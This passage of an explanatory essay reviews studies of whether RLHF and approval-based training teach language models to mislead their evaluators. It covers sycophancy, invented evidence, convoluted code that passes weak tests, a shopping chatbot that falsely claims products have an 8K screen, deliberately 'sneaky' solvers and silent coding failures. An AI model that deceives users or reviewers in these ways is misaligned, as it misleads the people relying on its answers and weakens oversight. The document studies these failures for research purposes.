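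Nearly all of this evidence concerns pictures, in which a target is either present or absent, and it may not apply to reading an argument or code. Researchers could test whether it does by giving two groups the same documents with the same plausible errors, adding conspicuous errors to one group's copies, and comparing how many of the plausible errors each group finds.

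## The RLHF experiment on convincing wrong answers and the dispute over it

None of the reviewers described so far helped train the system they checked. In RLHF, people's verdicts become the reward, so a model can gain from any error its raters miss, as the calculations for the proposed penalty showed. Real models will learn to make such errors only if raters sometimes prefer a wrong answer to a right one and training leads the model to wrong answers of that kind.

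### Wrong answers that raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the first condition in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 266 common misconceptions, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum or that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker. For each one, crowdworkers who could not look anything up chose between two replies to a user who believed it. One reply corrected the user and explained the mistake. The other argued persuasively that the user was right, which the researchers call sycophantic because it seeks approval by agreeing.

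People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The researchers measured difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, an Anthropic model, assigned to the misconception being true. People were therefore easiest to mislead on the items where the model came closest to being wrong, which would raise the covariance in the joint-failure formula. But the scale is crude, because Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so much of the ranking depends on tiny differences.

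The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored the persuasive wrong reply above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the wrong reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the wrong reply higher 45% of the time.

These wrong replies were unusually good because Sharma and colleagues had instructed a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts and used a reward model to pick the best. The experiment shows which replies raters would reward if a model gave them, but not that training leads a model to give them. Some kinds of sycophancy did increase during Claude 2's training. One was repeating a user's mistake. For example, the model would discuss a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's because the user had said it was hers, even though it could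 name the right poet when asked. Such mistakes are humanlike because the model copies them from a person, and that person is the least likely to notice them.

Evidence from ordinary preference data is more mixed. Raters reward some agreeable errors, but unevenly, and they also reward accuracy. In 15,000 comparisons from one of Anthropic's datasets, Sharma and colleagues found that people somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, but also favoured truthful ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that, in three datasets, the preferred replies were only somewhat more agreeable on average and ties were common. The largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

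### A reading task and a programming task

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the second condition in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge models' answers before and after training. They distinguish three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the score used in training, which comes from an automatic substitute for that person.

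Models have often exploited flaws in an automatic score in ways that people notice at once. Wen and colleagues mention a boat in a computer game that went round in circles hitting the same target, and a summarising model that earned high scores for barely readable text. A developer who sees such failures can reject the result. Wen and colleagues were looking for a more harmful case, in which the automatic score and the person judging the answer have the same weakness, so an answer that exploits the score also misleads the person. They call this unintended sophistry because the developers never asked for it.

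For the reading task they used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They reduced each question to two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. They first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate existing answers and arguments. They then ran RLHF twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' replies.

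For the programming task, Wen and colleagues trained Deepseek-Coder-7B on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem. They did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model was rewarded for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. True correctness correlated with them at only 0.49.

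Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run the code on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, saw each question only once and did not know which version of the model had answered it. Wen and colleagues originally hired 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped the careless ones, including readers who just agreed with the model. If anything, the evaluators were harder to fool than typical crowdworkers.

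They also had only three minutes, and an average passage takes about 15 minutes to read. Three minutes is enough to search for a name or check a quotation, but not to follow the whole story.

### More approval without more correct answers

Evaluators gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so an evaluator who was unsure counted as not having been fooled. RLHF raised approval in all three settings, while accuracy barely changed:

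| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, about 100 in each setting, so a rise in the rate cannot be explained by training shifting the errors to harder questions. The reading task had only two possible answers, so a model that was wrong both times must have chosen the same wrong answer, and only its argument changed. Evaluators approved that answer 41.0% of the time with the old argument and 65.1% of the time with the new one. In the joint-failure formula, the reviewer's chance of missing an error rose on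 the same questions.

The table can also be used to estimate surviving errors. Let A be the share of outputs that evaluators approve, V the share on which their verdict is wrong, and c the share that are correct. Adding A and V counts every correct output once, either as an approval or as a mistaken rejection, and every approved error twice. The share of outputs that are surviving errors is therefore

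(A + V − c) / 2.

If accuracy stayed the same, uncaught errors rose by about 11 per 100 outputs with the task-specific reward model, 8 with the general one and 14 in programming. Each point gained in accuracy would lower these figures by half a point. The model made about as many errors as before, unlike the neural translation system in Yamada's experiment, so nothing offset the lower catch rate.

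Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Reduced effort does not explain it either. Readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often approved a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

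### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, while the later ones were convincing. When asked about the effects of making academic journals free to read, the trained model supported the wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model also became better at picking real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can mislead even an evaluator who looks up the quotation.

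RLHF also made the arguments of Wen and colleagues' model more consistent, without making the model more accurate. Before RLHF, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. Readers in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment had often relied on such contradictions to overrule ChatGPT.

Wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those written after it could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. Some of the later programs were further from correct than the ones they replaced. In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier one passed 58.3% of the official tests and the later one 26.8%. The earlier program was modular, and evaluators could easily find the fault in one of its parts. The later one was a hard-to-follow set of nested loops and conditions, so evaluators had to rely on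 testing it, and it passed every test they wrote.

Evaluators often began by looking for code that would fail in unusual cases, such as the first item in a list. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a ticket clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier program had a line that checked the previous two customers, even for the first customer, and evaluators easily spotted it. The later program was also wrong but had no such line.

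This gives some support to Schneier and Sanders. Programmers know to look for such slips because people often make them. Training made these slips rarer, so the evaluators' practice in catching them became less useful. In this respect, the errors became harder to catch because they were less humanlike.

The wrong programs also became less intelligible. They had fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. A penalty on unintelligible mistakes would have discouraged this change. In the reading task, however, the least intelligible answers were the earlier ones that changed sides halfway, and the same penalty would have encouraged the model to replace them with coherent arguments for the wrong answer. The penalty's effect on the catch rate therefore depends on how reviewers find errors. Clear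 code helps reviewers who read it, but reviewers who have no time to read the source passage may notice a wrong answer only when the argument for it is incoherent.

An automatic detector did not help either. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from Wen and colleagues' own model.

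### Training on the true answers

To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. The reading model earned a reward only for the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the flawed rewards.

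This result came about differently in the two tasks. In the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched how often they were right. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the argument. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counts as not being fooled. The control's lower false positive rate there was therefore partly due to its poor arguments, which must also have made its correct answers hard to recognise.

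### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the effect may come from faults in the training code. They presented this critique at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a year after Wen and colleagues presented the original there. They had set out to build on the experiment, and they reproduced its training results with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

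In their post on ICLR Blogposts, they report two likely causes in the code. First, the training program cut every story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When they gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged that the shortened one lacked enough information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. Second, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story.

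Under these conditions the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it from the story anyway. So arguing persuasively was almost the only way for the model to earn more reward. In the earlier reward calculation, this corresponds to a chance close to zero that the rater catches a plausible error.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper does not mention these limits. A table of training data in the appendix does list the reward model's inputs without a story. But the table also omits the story from the inputs of the reading model, which was given the beginning of each story, so a reader could hardly have learned from the table what either model was given.

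The control experiment slightly complicates this explanation, because rewarding true correctness did improve accuracy in the reading task. It seems likely, though it is not stated, that the control used the same shortened stories. If so, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, perhaps from their wording, but it did not learn even this from the flawed reward.

Chandna and colleagues next repeated the training with the general reward model and three changes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from about chance to just over 70%, and reward rose with it. They no longer saw reward hacking, by which they mean reward rising while accuracy falls.

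They also tried the new model and the new prompts with the old restrictions on access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the reward hacking was absent even though the information was still missing, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for it. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed. The prompts describe a checker that marks each quotation in an argument as verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified ones. This directly guards against invented quotations, one of the main tricks that Wen and colleagues observed.

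Their definition of reward hacking also matters because Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy barely changed, not that accuracy fell. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance would still fit that description. Only a human study could show whether the arguments from this run were misleading, and Chandna and colleagues did not conduct one. They re-ran one of the three settings, and each run used eight high-end processors for about three days.

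Their objections to the programming task are milder. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A model that gets no reward for an unfinished program might learn to write dense code. That could explain part of the loss of readability, but it less easily explains why the programs passed the evaluators' tests. Here the reward also partly reflected correctness, since a program had to pass two tests to earn it. The programming result therefore seems the more robust of the two, although it comes from training against a weak automatic check rather than human ratings.

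### The authors' reply and what remains

Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed supervision was intentional. They argued that real raters lack the time to check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without access to the article is a reasonable imitation of them. The human judges in the earlier study that supplied the verdicts had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other aids, including a tool for verifying quotations.

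The reply is a stronger defense of the reward model than of the shortened stories. Developers often have to rely on raters who cannot check everything, and Wen and colleagues' own evaluators, with three minutes per passage, were in much the same position. But developers would normally try to avoid training a model mostly on questions it cannot answer. Users do often ask questions that a model cannot answer. The model should then admit that it does not know, but this experiment required it to choose A or B and defend the choice.

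Whatever the cause, people approved many more wrong answers after the model was trained, and nobody had told it to mislead them or trained it on examples of deception. The experiment is good evidence that optimising for approval can teach a model to be persuasive when its raters cannot check its answers and it is unlikely to be right. Chandna and colleagues accept that this incentive exists and note that it has already led real systems trained on users' reactions to mislead users. But the increases of 18 to 24 percentage points in the false positive rate are not a reliable estimate for ordinary RLHF, in which raters can check some answers and the model can learn to give correct ones.

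The corrected run shows how much this second possibility matters. The model began at 49% accuracy, which means 51 errors per 100 answers, and at the original false positive rate of 46.7% people would accept about 24 of them. At 72% accuracy, it makes 28 errors. Even if people accepted these as often as they accepted the misleading answers in the original experiment, 70.2% of the time, they would accept only about 20. The false positive rate would have to exceed 85% for people to accept more errors than before the training. Nobody has measured that rate for the corrected model, so its remaining errors might be more or less convincing than before.

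### When the model has the facts

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that had access to the facts and so might have had no need to mislead. The chatbot advised customers choosing among three products. It could see a table of each product's features, while the customers had to rely on what it told them. A larger language model played the customers and rated the chatbot immediately after each conversation. Liang and colleagues compared these ratings with how well the chosen product met the customer's needs. A product that lacked a required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

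As training continued, satisfaction rose and the average score fell below zero, so the customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the customer wanted an 8K screen. None of the products had one, but the trained chatbot claimed that two did. The chatbot had access to the table, so missing information cannot explain this error, though it might explain those in the reading experiment.

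Liang and colleagues then changed only the timing of the ratings, so that the simulated customer rated the chatbot after learning whether the purchase had worked out. The average score became positive, and the chatbot admitted that no product had 8K resolution. In a later study with real participants, this chatbot also produced better outcomes and greater satisfaction than the one trained on immediate ratings. However, the ratings used in training all came from a language model, and the chatbots were small models like those of Wen and colleagues. The experiment shows how strongly the outcome depends on what raters know when they rate, but it doesn't measure how often human raters are this badly informed.

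*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined similar shopping conversations, counting misleading language instead of bad purchases. It found that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but all four types of misleading language it tracked became more common. These included unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

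### Later studies with people

Larger experiments have since tested how persuasive models affect people, but with different aims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments in which language models tried to change their political opinions. One method was similar to RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the highest-scoring one.

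With open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points on average. With commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the gain was only about 0.6 points. Across the study, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is good evidence from real people that selecting for persuasiveness can reduce accuracy, even in models much larger than those Wen and colleagues used. But persuasion was the stated goal and nothing in the reward favoured accuracy, whereas ordinary raters usually try to reward accuracy, even if they sometimes fail.

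Models can also mislead people on questions with a definite answer when instructed to. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people taking a quiz for a reward. It lowered their accuracy when it argued for wrong answers, and it was more persuasive than people paid to do the same. Unlike the human persuaders' influence, the model's waned over repeated interactions. Evaluators might therefore be harder to fool after seeing one model's arguments for weeks than after a few hours, which is another reason not to generalise from the size of Wen and colleagues' effect.

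A study from 2026 returned to the reviewer's task of telling right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people answers by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school and could follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. The researchers assigned 25 people to each type of explanation:

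| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not really support their conclusion that the model's reasoning is "persuasive but not informative". Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion somewhat better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones. But the increase was 14 points for right answers and only four for wrong ones. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so a four-point difference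 could easily be due to chance.

The increases here are all far smaller than the 24 points in the reading experiment, but the two studies measure different things. Wen and colleagues compared arguments from one model before and after RLHF. Palod and colleagues compared showing people an explanation with showing them none, and had no version of the model from before its training. They suggest that RLHF made the one-sided arguments more persuasive, but they did not test this. People who saw only R1's answer already accepted more than half of its wrong answers, so the catch rate was low with or without an explanation.

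The participants also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their verdicts were correct. When they did not, they accepted only 36%, and 67% of their verdicts were correct. It follows from these figures that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, compared with 45% of the others. Unhelpful reasoning was therefore a weak sign that an answer was wrong. Participants gave the rating after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. But if the warning sign is real, training a model to explain its wrong answers as clearly as its right ones would remove it.

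## Training solutions to be easy to check

Training a model to explain its answers clearly need not make its wrong answers harder to catch if the reward also depends on whether the answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a reward on grade-school word problems with known answers in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They adapted an idea from theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. They wanted a large model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, and hoped this would make the solutions easier for people to check too.

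### A helpful solver, a sneaky solver and a small verifier

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but OpenAI had used about a thousand times less computing power to train the verifier than the solver. The solver has two roles, and its prompt determines which one it plays. The helpful solver earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky solver for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Training goes in rounds:

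1. The verifier learns from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, labelled with the help of the known answers, to give the right ones higher scores.
2. The solver trains in both roles against that verifier, on a separate set of problems.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including the wrong ones that fooled it, and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

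A trick that works in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. With each round, the sneaky solver needed more training to produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

To calculate the reward, the researchers take a batch of solutions to the same problem and subtract the batch's average score from each one. If V is the result, the helpful solver earns:

| | Score above average | Score below average |
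|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +V | −1 |
| Wrong solution | −V | −1 |

The signs in the middle column are reversed for the sneaky solver. Unlike in ordinary RLHF, the helpful solver gets its lowest reward for a very convincing wrong solution.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the game has a stable outcome exactly when two conditions hold. The helpful solver must get every problem right and convince the verifier each time, and the verifier must reject every wrong solution that a solver of the same type could write. No errors would then remain. Real models meet neither condition, so we can learn little from the theory about the errors a helpful solver still makes.

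### What people could judge in 45 seconds

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgments on roughly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and got no feedback on whether they were right. The solutions came from the original model, the helpful solver after each round, and a comparison model trained only to reach the right final answer.

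The comparison model became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Contractors took longer to judge them and made "nearly twice as many errors" as with less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The contractors judged less accurately because they could not follow the text, which supports Schneier and Sanders's wish for intelligible output.

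With the helpful solver, contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although it solved many more problems. (Kirchner and colleagues show the contractors' accuracy in charts and give no percentages in the text.)

With the sneaky solver, people's accuracy fell over the rounds as its mistakes became subtler. One early solution, to a problem about the length of three exams, contains three arithmetic errors: 45 + 90 = 110, 3 × 60 = 150 and 150 − 110 = 33. In a later one, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three. The rest of the working follows correctly from that one slip, which a person could easily have made.

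The evidence about the sneaky solver is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue could have caused some of the fall in accuracy, and practice could have made the fall smaller than it would otherwise have been. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

### Why the true answers matter

The two solvers are the same model with different prompts, and both are rewarded for convincing the same verifier. Their rewards differ only in whether the answer has to be right or wrong, yet people got better at judging one solver's answers and apparently worse at judging the other's. Whether errors become harder to catch therefore depends on whether the reward requires the answer to be right, as well as on the pressure to look acceptable. The rewards in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment required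 right answers only weakly or not at all.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver for the verifier's score alone, which is closer to ordinary RLHF. The verifier still learned from the true answers between rounds, but the solver's reward no longer depended on being right. They ended each round when the solver's accuracy dropped below 20%. This took longer with later verifiers, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds, again in the pilot study.

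Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, removed the true answers from training altogether. A small model, Qwen3-4B, solved grade-school problems, judged its own answers and trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou used the answer key only to measure the results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Answers that the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
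| Wrong answers that the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The number of wrong answers that the judge accepted therefore rose from about 51 to 72 per 100 answers. Judges from other developers, which played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points.

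The effect is smaller when the model is wrong less often, because there are fewer errors for the judge to miss. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy, and the judge overestimated its accuracy by less than nine percentage points after training.

Zhou also found a partial substitute for true answers. After training, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but one that had to write down its own answer before comparing the two accepted only 1.2%. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, about 7% here. In another experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and its verdict was used as the reward. This judge accepted none of about 380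 wrong answers.

Committing to an answer first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. It also helps less if the judge and the solver tend to make the same mistakes, so it would protect a human judge less against a model with humanlike errors.

### The helpful solver's remaining errors

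Kirchner and colleagues do not report how many of the helpful solver's wrong solutions contractors caught. They measure accuracy on a balanced set, which is the average of the share of wrong solutions that contractors catch and the share of correct ones they accept. Suppose contractors first accept 70% of correct solutions and catch 80% of wrong ones, so their accuracy is 75%. If they later accept 95% and catch 65%, their accuracy rises to 80% although they miss more errors. The improvement over the rounds could in principle have come entirely from contractors recognising correct solutions more easily.

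A separate catch rate from the same data would also need adjusting. The researchers took at most one right and one wrong solution from 128 attempts at each problem, and left out problems on which all attempts were right or all were wrong. A problem that the solver gets wrong once in 128 attempts counts as much as one it gets wrong 127 times, though in ordinary use the second would produce 127 times as many errors. If people find solutions to the problems the solver often gets wrong harder to judge, as they did with the comparison model, they will catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the study.

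The reward also doesn't push the remaining errors towards being conspicuous. Suppose four wrong solutions to a problem have adjusted scores of 2, 0.4, −0.9 and −1.5. In the helpful role, they earn −2, −0.4, −1 and −1. The most convincing solution earns the lowest reward, but the one that earns the highest is slightly more convincing than average, not the most obviously wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because it trained better than the alternative they tried, a flat penalty of −2 for every wrong solution. The flat penalty would not have favoured conspicuous errors either, and they did not test it on people.

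Some indirect evidence suggests that the helpful solver's errors did not become harder to catch. In each round, the researchers gave the verifier equal numbers of right and wrong solutions by that round's helpful solver. The solution it scored highest was right more often in later rounds. If people resemble the verifier in this respect, they should also have become better at telling the helpful solver's errors from its correct work. But unlike the contractors, the verifier had trained on many sneaky solutions.

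### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses in exchange for being easier to check. OpenAI reports that the method raised accuracy half as much as training only for correct answers did. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) lists the resulting accuracies as 60% with the method and 80% with training only for correct answers.

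The checkable model thus made about twice as many errors, and people misjudged the comparison model's solutions nearly twice as often. These differences may roughly cancel out. The following example assumes that reviewers misjudge 15% of the checkable solutions and 30% of the others, whether the solutions are right or wrong:

| Per 100 problems | Trained to be checkable | Trained only for correct answers |
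|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 40 | 20 |
| Surviving errors | 6 | 6 |
| Correct solutions that reviewers accept | 51 | 56 |

On these assumptions, the higher catch rate does not reduce the number of errors that get past reviewers, and users receive five fewer correct solutions. But the example probably favors the comparison model. Contractors had the most trouble judging its solutions to problems it could not reliably solve. Most of its errors would be on those problems, so reviewers would miss more than 30% of them. A reviewer with more than 45 seconds might miss fewer. Checkability training is a clearer improvement over the original model, because the solver makes fewer errors and people judge its solutions about as well.

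Part of the loss in accuracy may be avoidable. The helpful and sneaky solvers share a network, which may be why the helpful one became less accurate towards the end of each round. The solver also has to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to turn its rough work into a clear solution.

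### Rewriting a finished solution

Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it is given the true answer and must argue for a different one. The verifier learns from true answers, as before.

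The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost:

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
| Model trained in Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The last row probably exaggerates the advantage. Kim and Lee used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and accuracy fell far more in their version of the original game than in Kirchner and colleagues'. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be partly because the model could not reason privately before writing its solution.

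The translator also has to rewrite the 43% of solutions that are wrong. In Kim and Lee's theoretical version of the game, the translator earns more for making these convincing too, and they note in their proof that the faithful and sneaky translators are then both trying to trick the verifier. For training, they changed the rule so that a convincing version of a wrong answer loses reward. The translator writes four versions at a time, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the solver was wrong, a version that keeps its answer and has an above-average rescaled score V earns −V. A version that scores below average earns −2, as does one that changes the answer, even if it corrects the mistake.

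With only four versions, V cannot exceed about 1.73. A wrong solution that is more convincing than average therefore always does better than one that is less convincing than average or one that has been corrected. The least convincing of the above-average versions does best, but the rule still discourages the translator from making a wrong answer look doubtful. A flat penalty smaller than the penalty for convincing errors would avoid this, though it might make the training less stable.

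Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge, and one of their examples gives some reason for doubt. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, for a total of 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates that 3 × 42 = 126 and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same working but answers 126. A hurried reviewer could well prefer the wrong solution, because its answer matches the last line of its working.

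### Harder tasks and newer models

Today's strongest models rarely get grade-school problems wrong, so the loss of accuracy matters more on harder tasks. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for correct answers only. To measure checkability, they removed the answer from the model's reasoning and asked another model to infer it, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if both attempts gave the same result. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks, mostly where accuracy improved only moderately. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correctness also produced the reasoning that an AI judge rated least readable.

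When Yu and colleagues added a reward for sufficient reasoning, the reasoning became easier to check and accuracy stayed about the same, so the legibility tax is not inevitable. But their reward treats errors quite differently from Kirchner and colleagues' rule. A correct answer adds 1 point and sufficient reasoning adds another, so a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning scores the same as a correct answer without it. Like Schneier and Sanders's penalty, this scores an intelligible error higher than an unintelligible one. Yu and colleagues did not measure how often anyone caught the remaining errors.

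Known answers are also less useful in advanced mathematics, where the reasoning matters as much as the result. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) observes that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. Its developers trained a verifier to judge whole proofs and used it to reward the model that writes them. To keep improving the verifier, they used more computation to label new proofs that were hard to check. This extends the approach to problems without an answer key, but the labels are only as reliable as the verifier that produces them, and a solver may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

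No recent study has repeated the contractors' test with people on harder tasks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research on verification either uses it for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. In the closest substitute, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito used small language models as reviewers. They collected reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles, then gave weaker models the first part of correct reasoning and counted how often they could finish the problem. Reasoning by more accurate models tended to be somewhat less helpful. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 in helpfulness.

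Roytburg and colleagues also measured the small reviewers' catch rate separately from their false alarms. In mathematics, reviewers caught more errors by models whose reasoning was more helpful in the first test. On the logic puzzles, they raised fewer false alarms about those models but caught no more of their errors. In science, the apparent benefits disappeared once the researchers accounted for reasoning length, probably because a small model cannot check a fact it does not know. So reasoning that is easier to follow can make reviewers more accurate overall without helping them catch more errors. Kirchner and colleagues' balanced accuracy figures don't show whether this happened with their contractors.

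## Coding assistants whose errors stopped causing crashes

Running a program is an easy way to check it. If the code tries to read data that do not exist, the program stops with an error message, and even a careless reviewer learns that something is wrong. But code can also run and produce a wrong result without any warning, which programmers call a silent failure. In *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a January 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, Jamie Twiss argues that newer assistants fail silently more often. Twiss runs Carrington Labs, a company that builds credit-risk models for lenders.

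His test was a short Python program that reads a table from a file and adds 1 to a column called "index_value". The table has no such column, so the program crashes. Twiss gave several models the error message and asked them to fix the problem and return only code. No code could do that, because the fault lay in the data. The best a model could do was point this out or keep the error visible. One expression makes the difference between a loud failure and a silent one:

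```python
# Loud: the program stops, because the column does not exist
df["new_column"] = df["index_value"] + 1

# Silent: the program runs and fills the column with row numbers
df["new_column"] = df.index + 1
```

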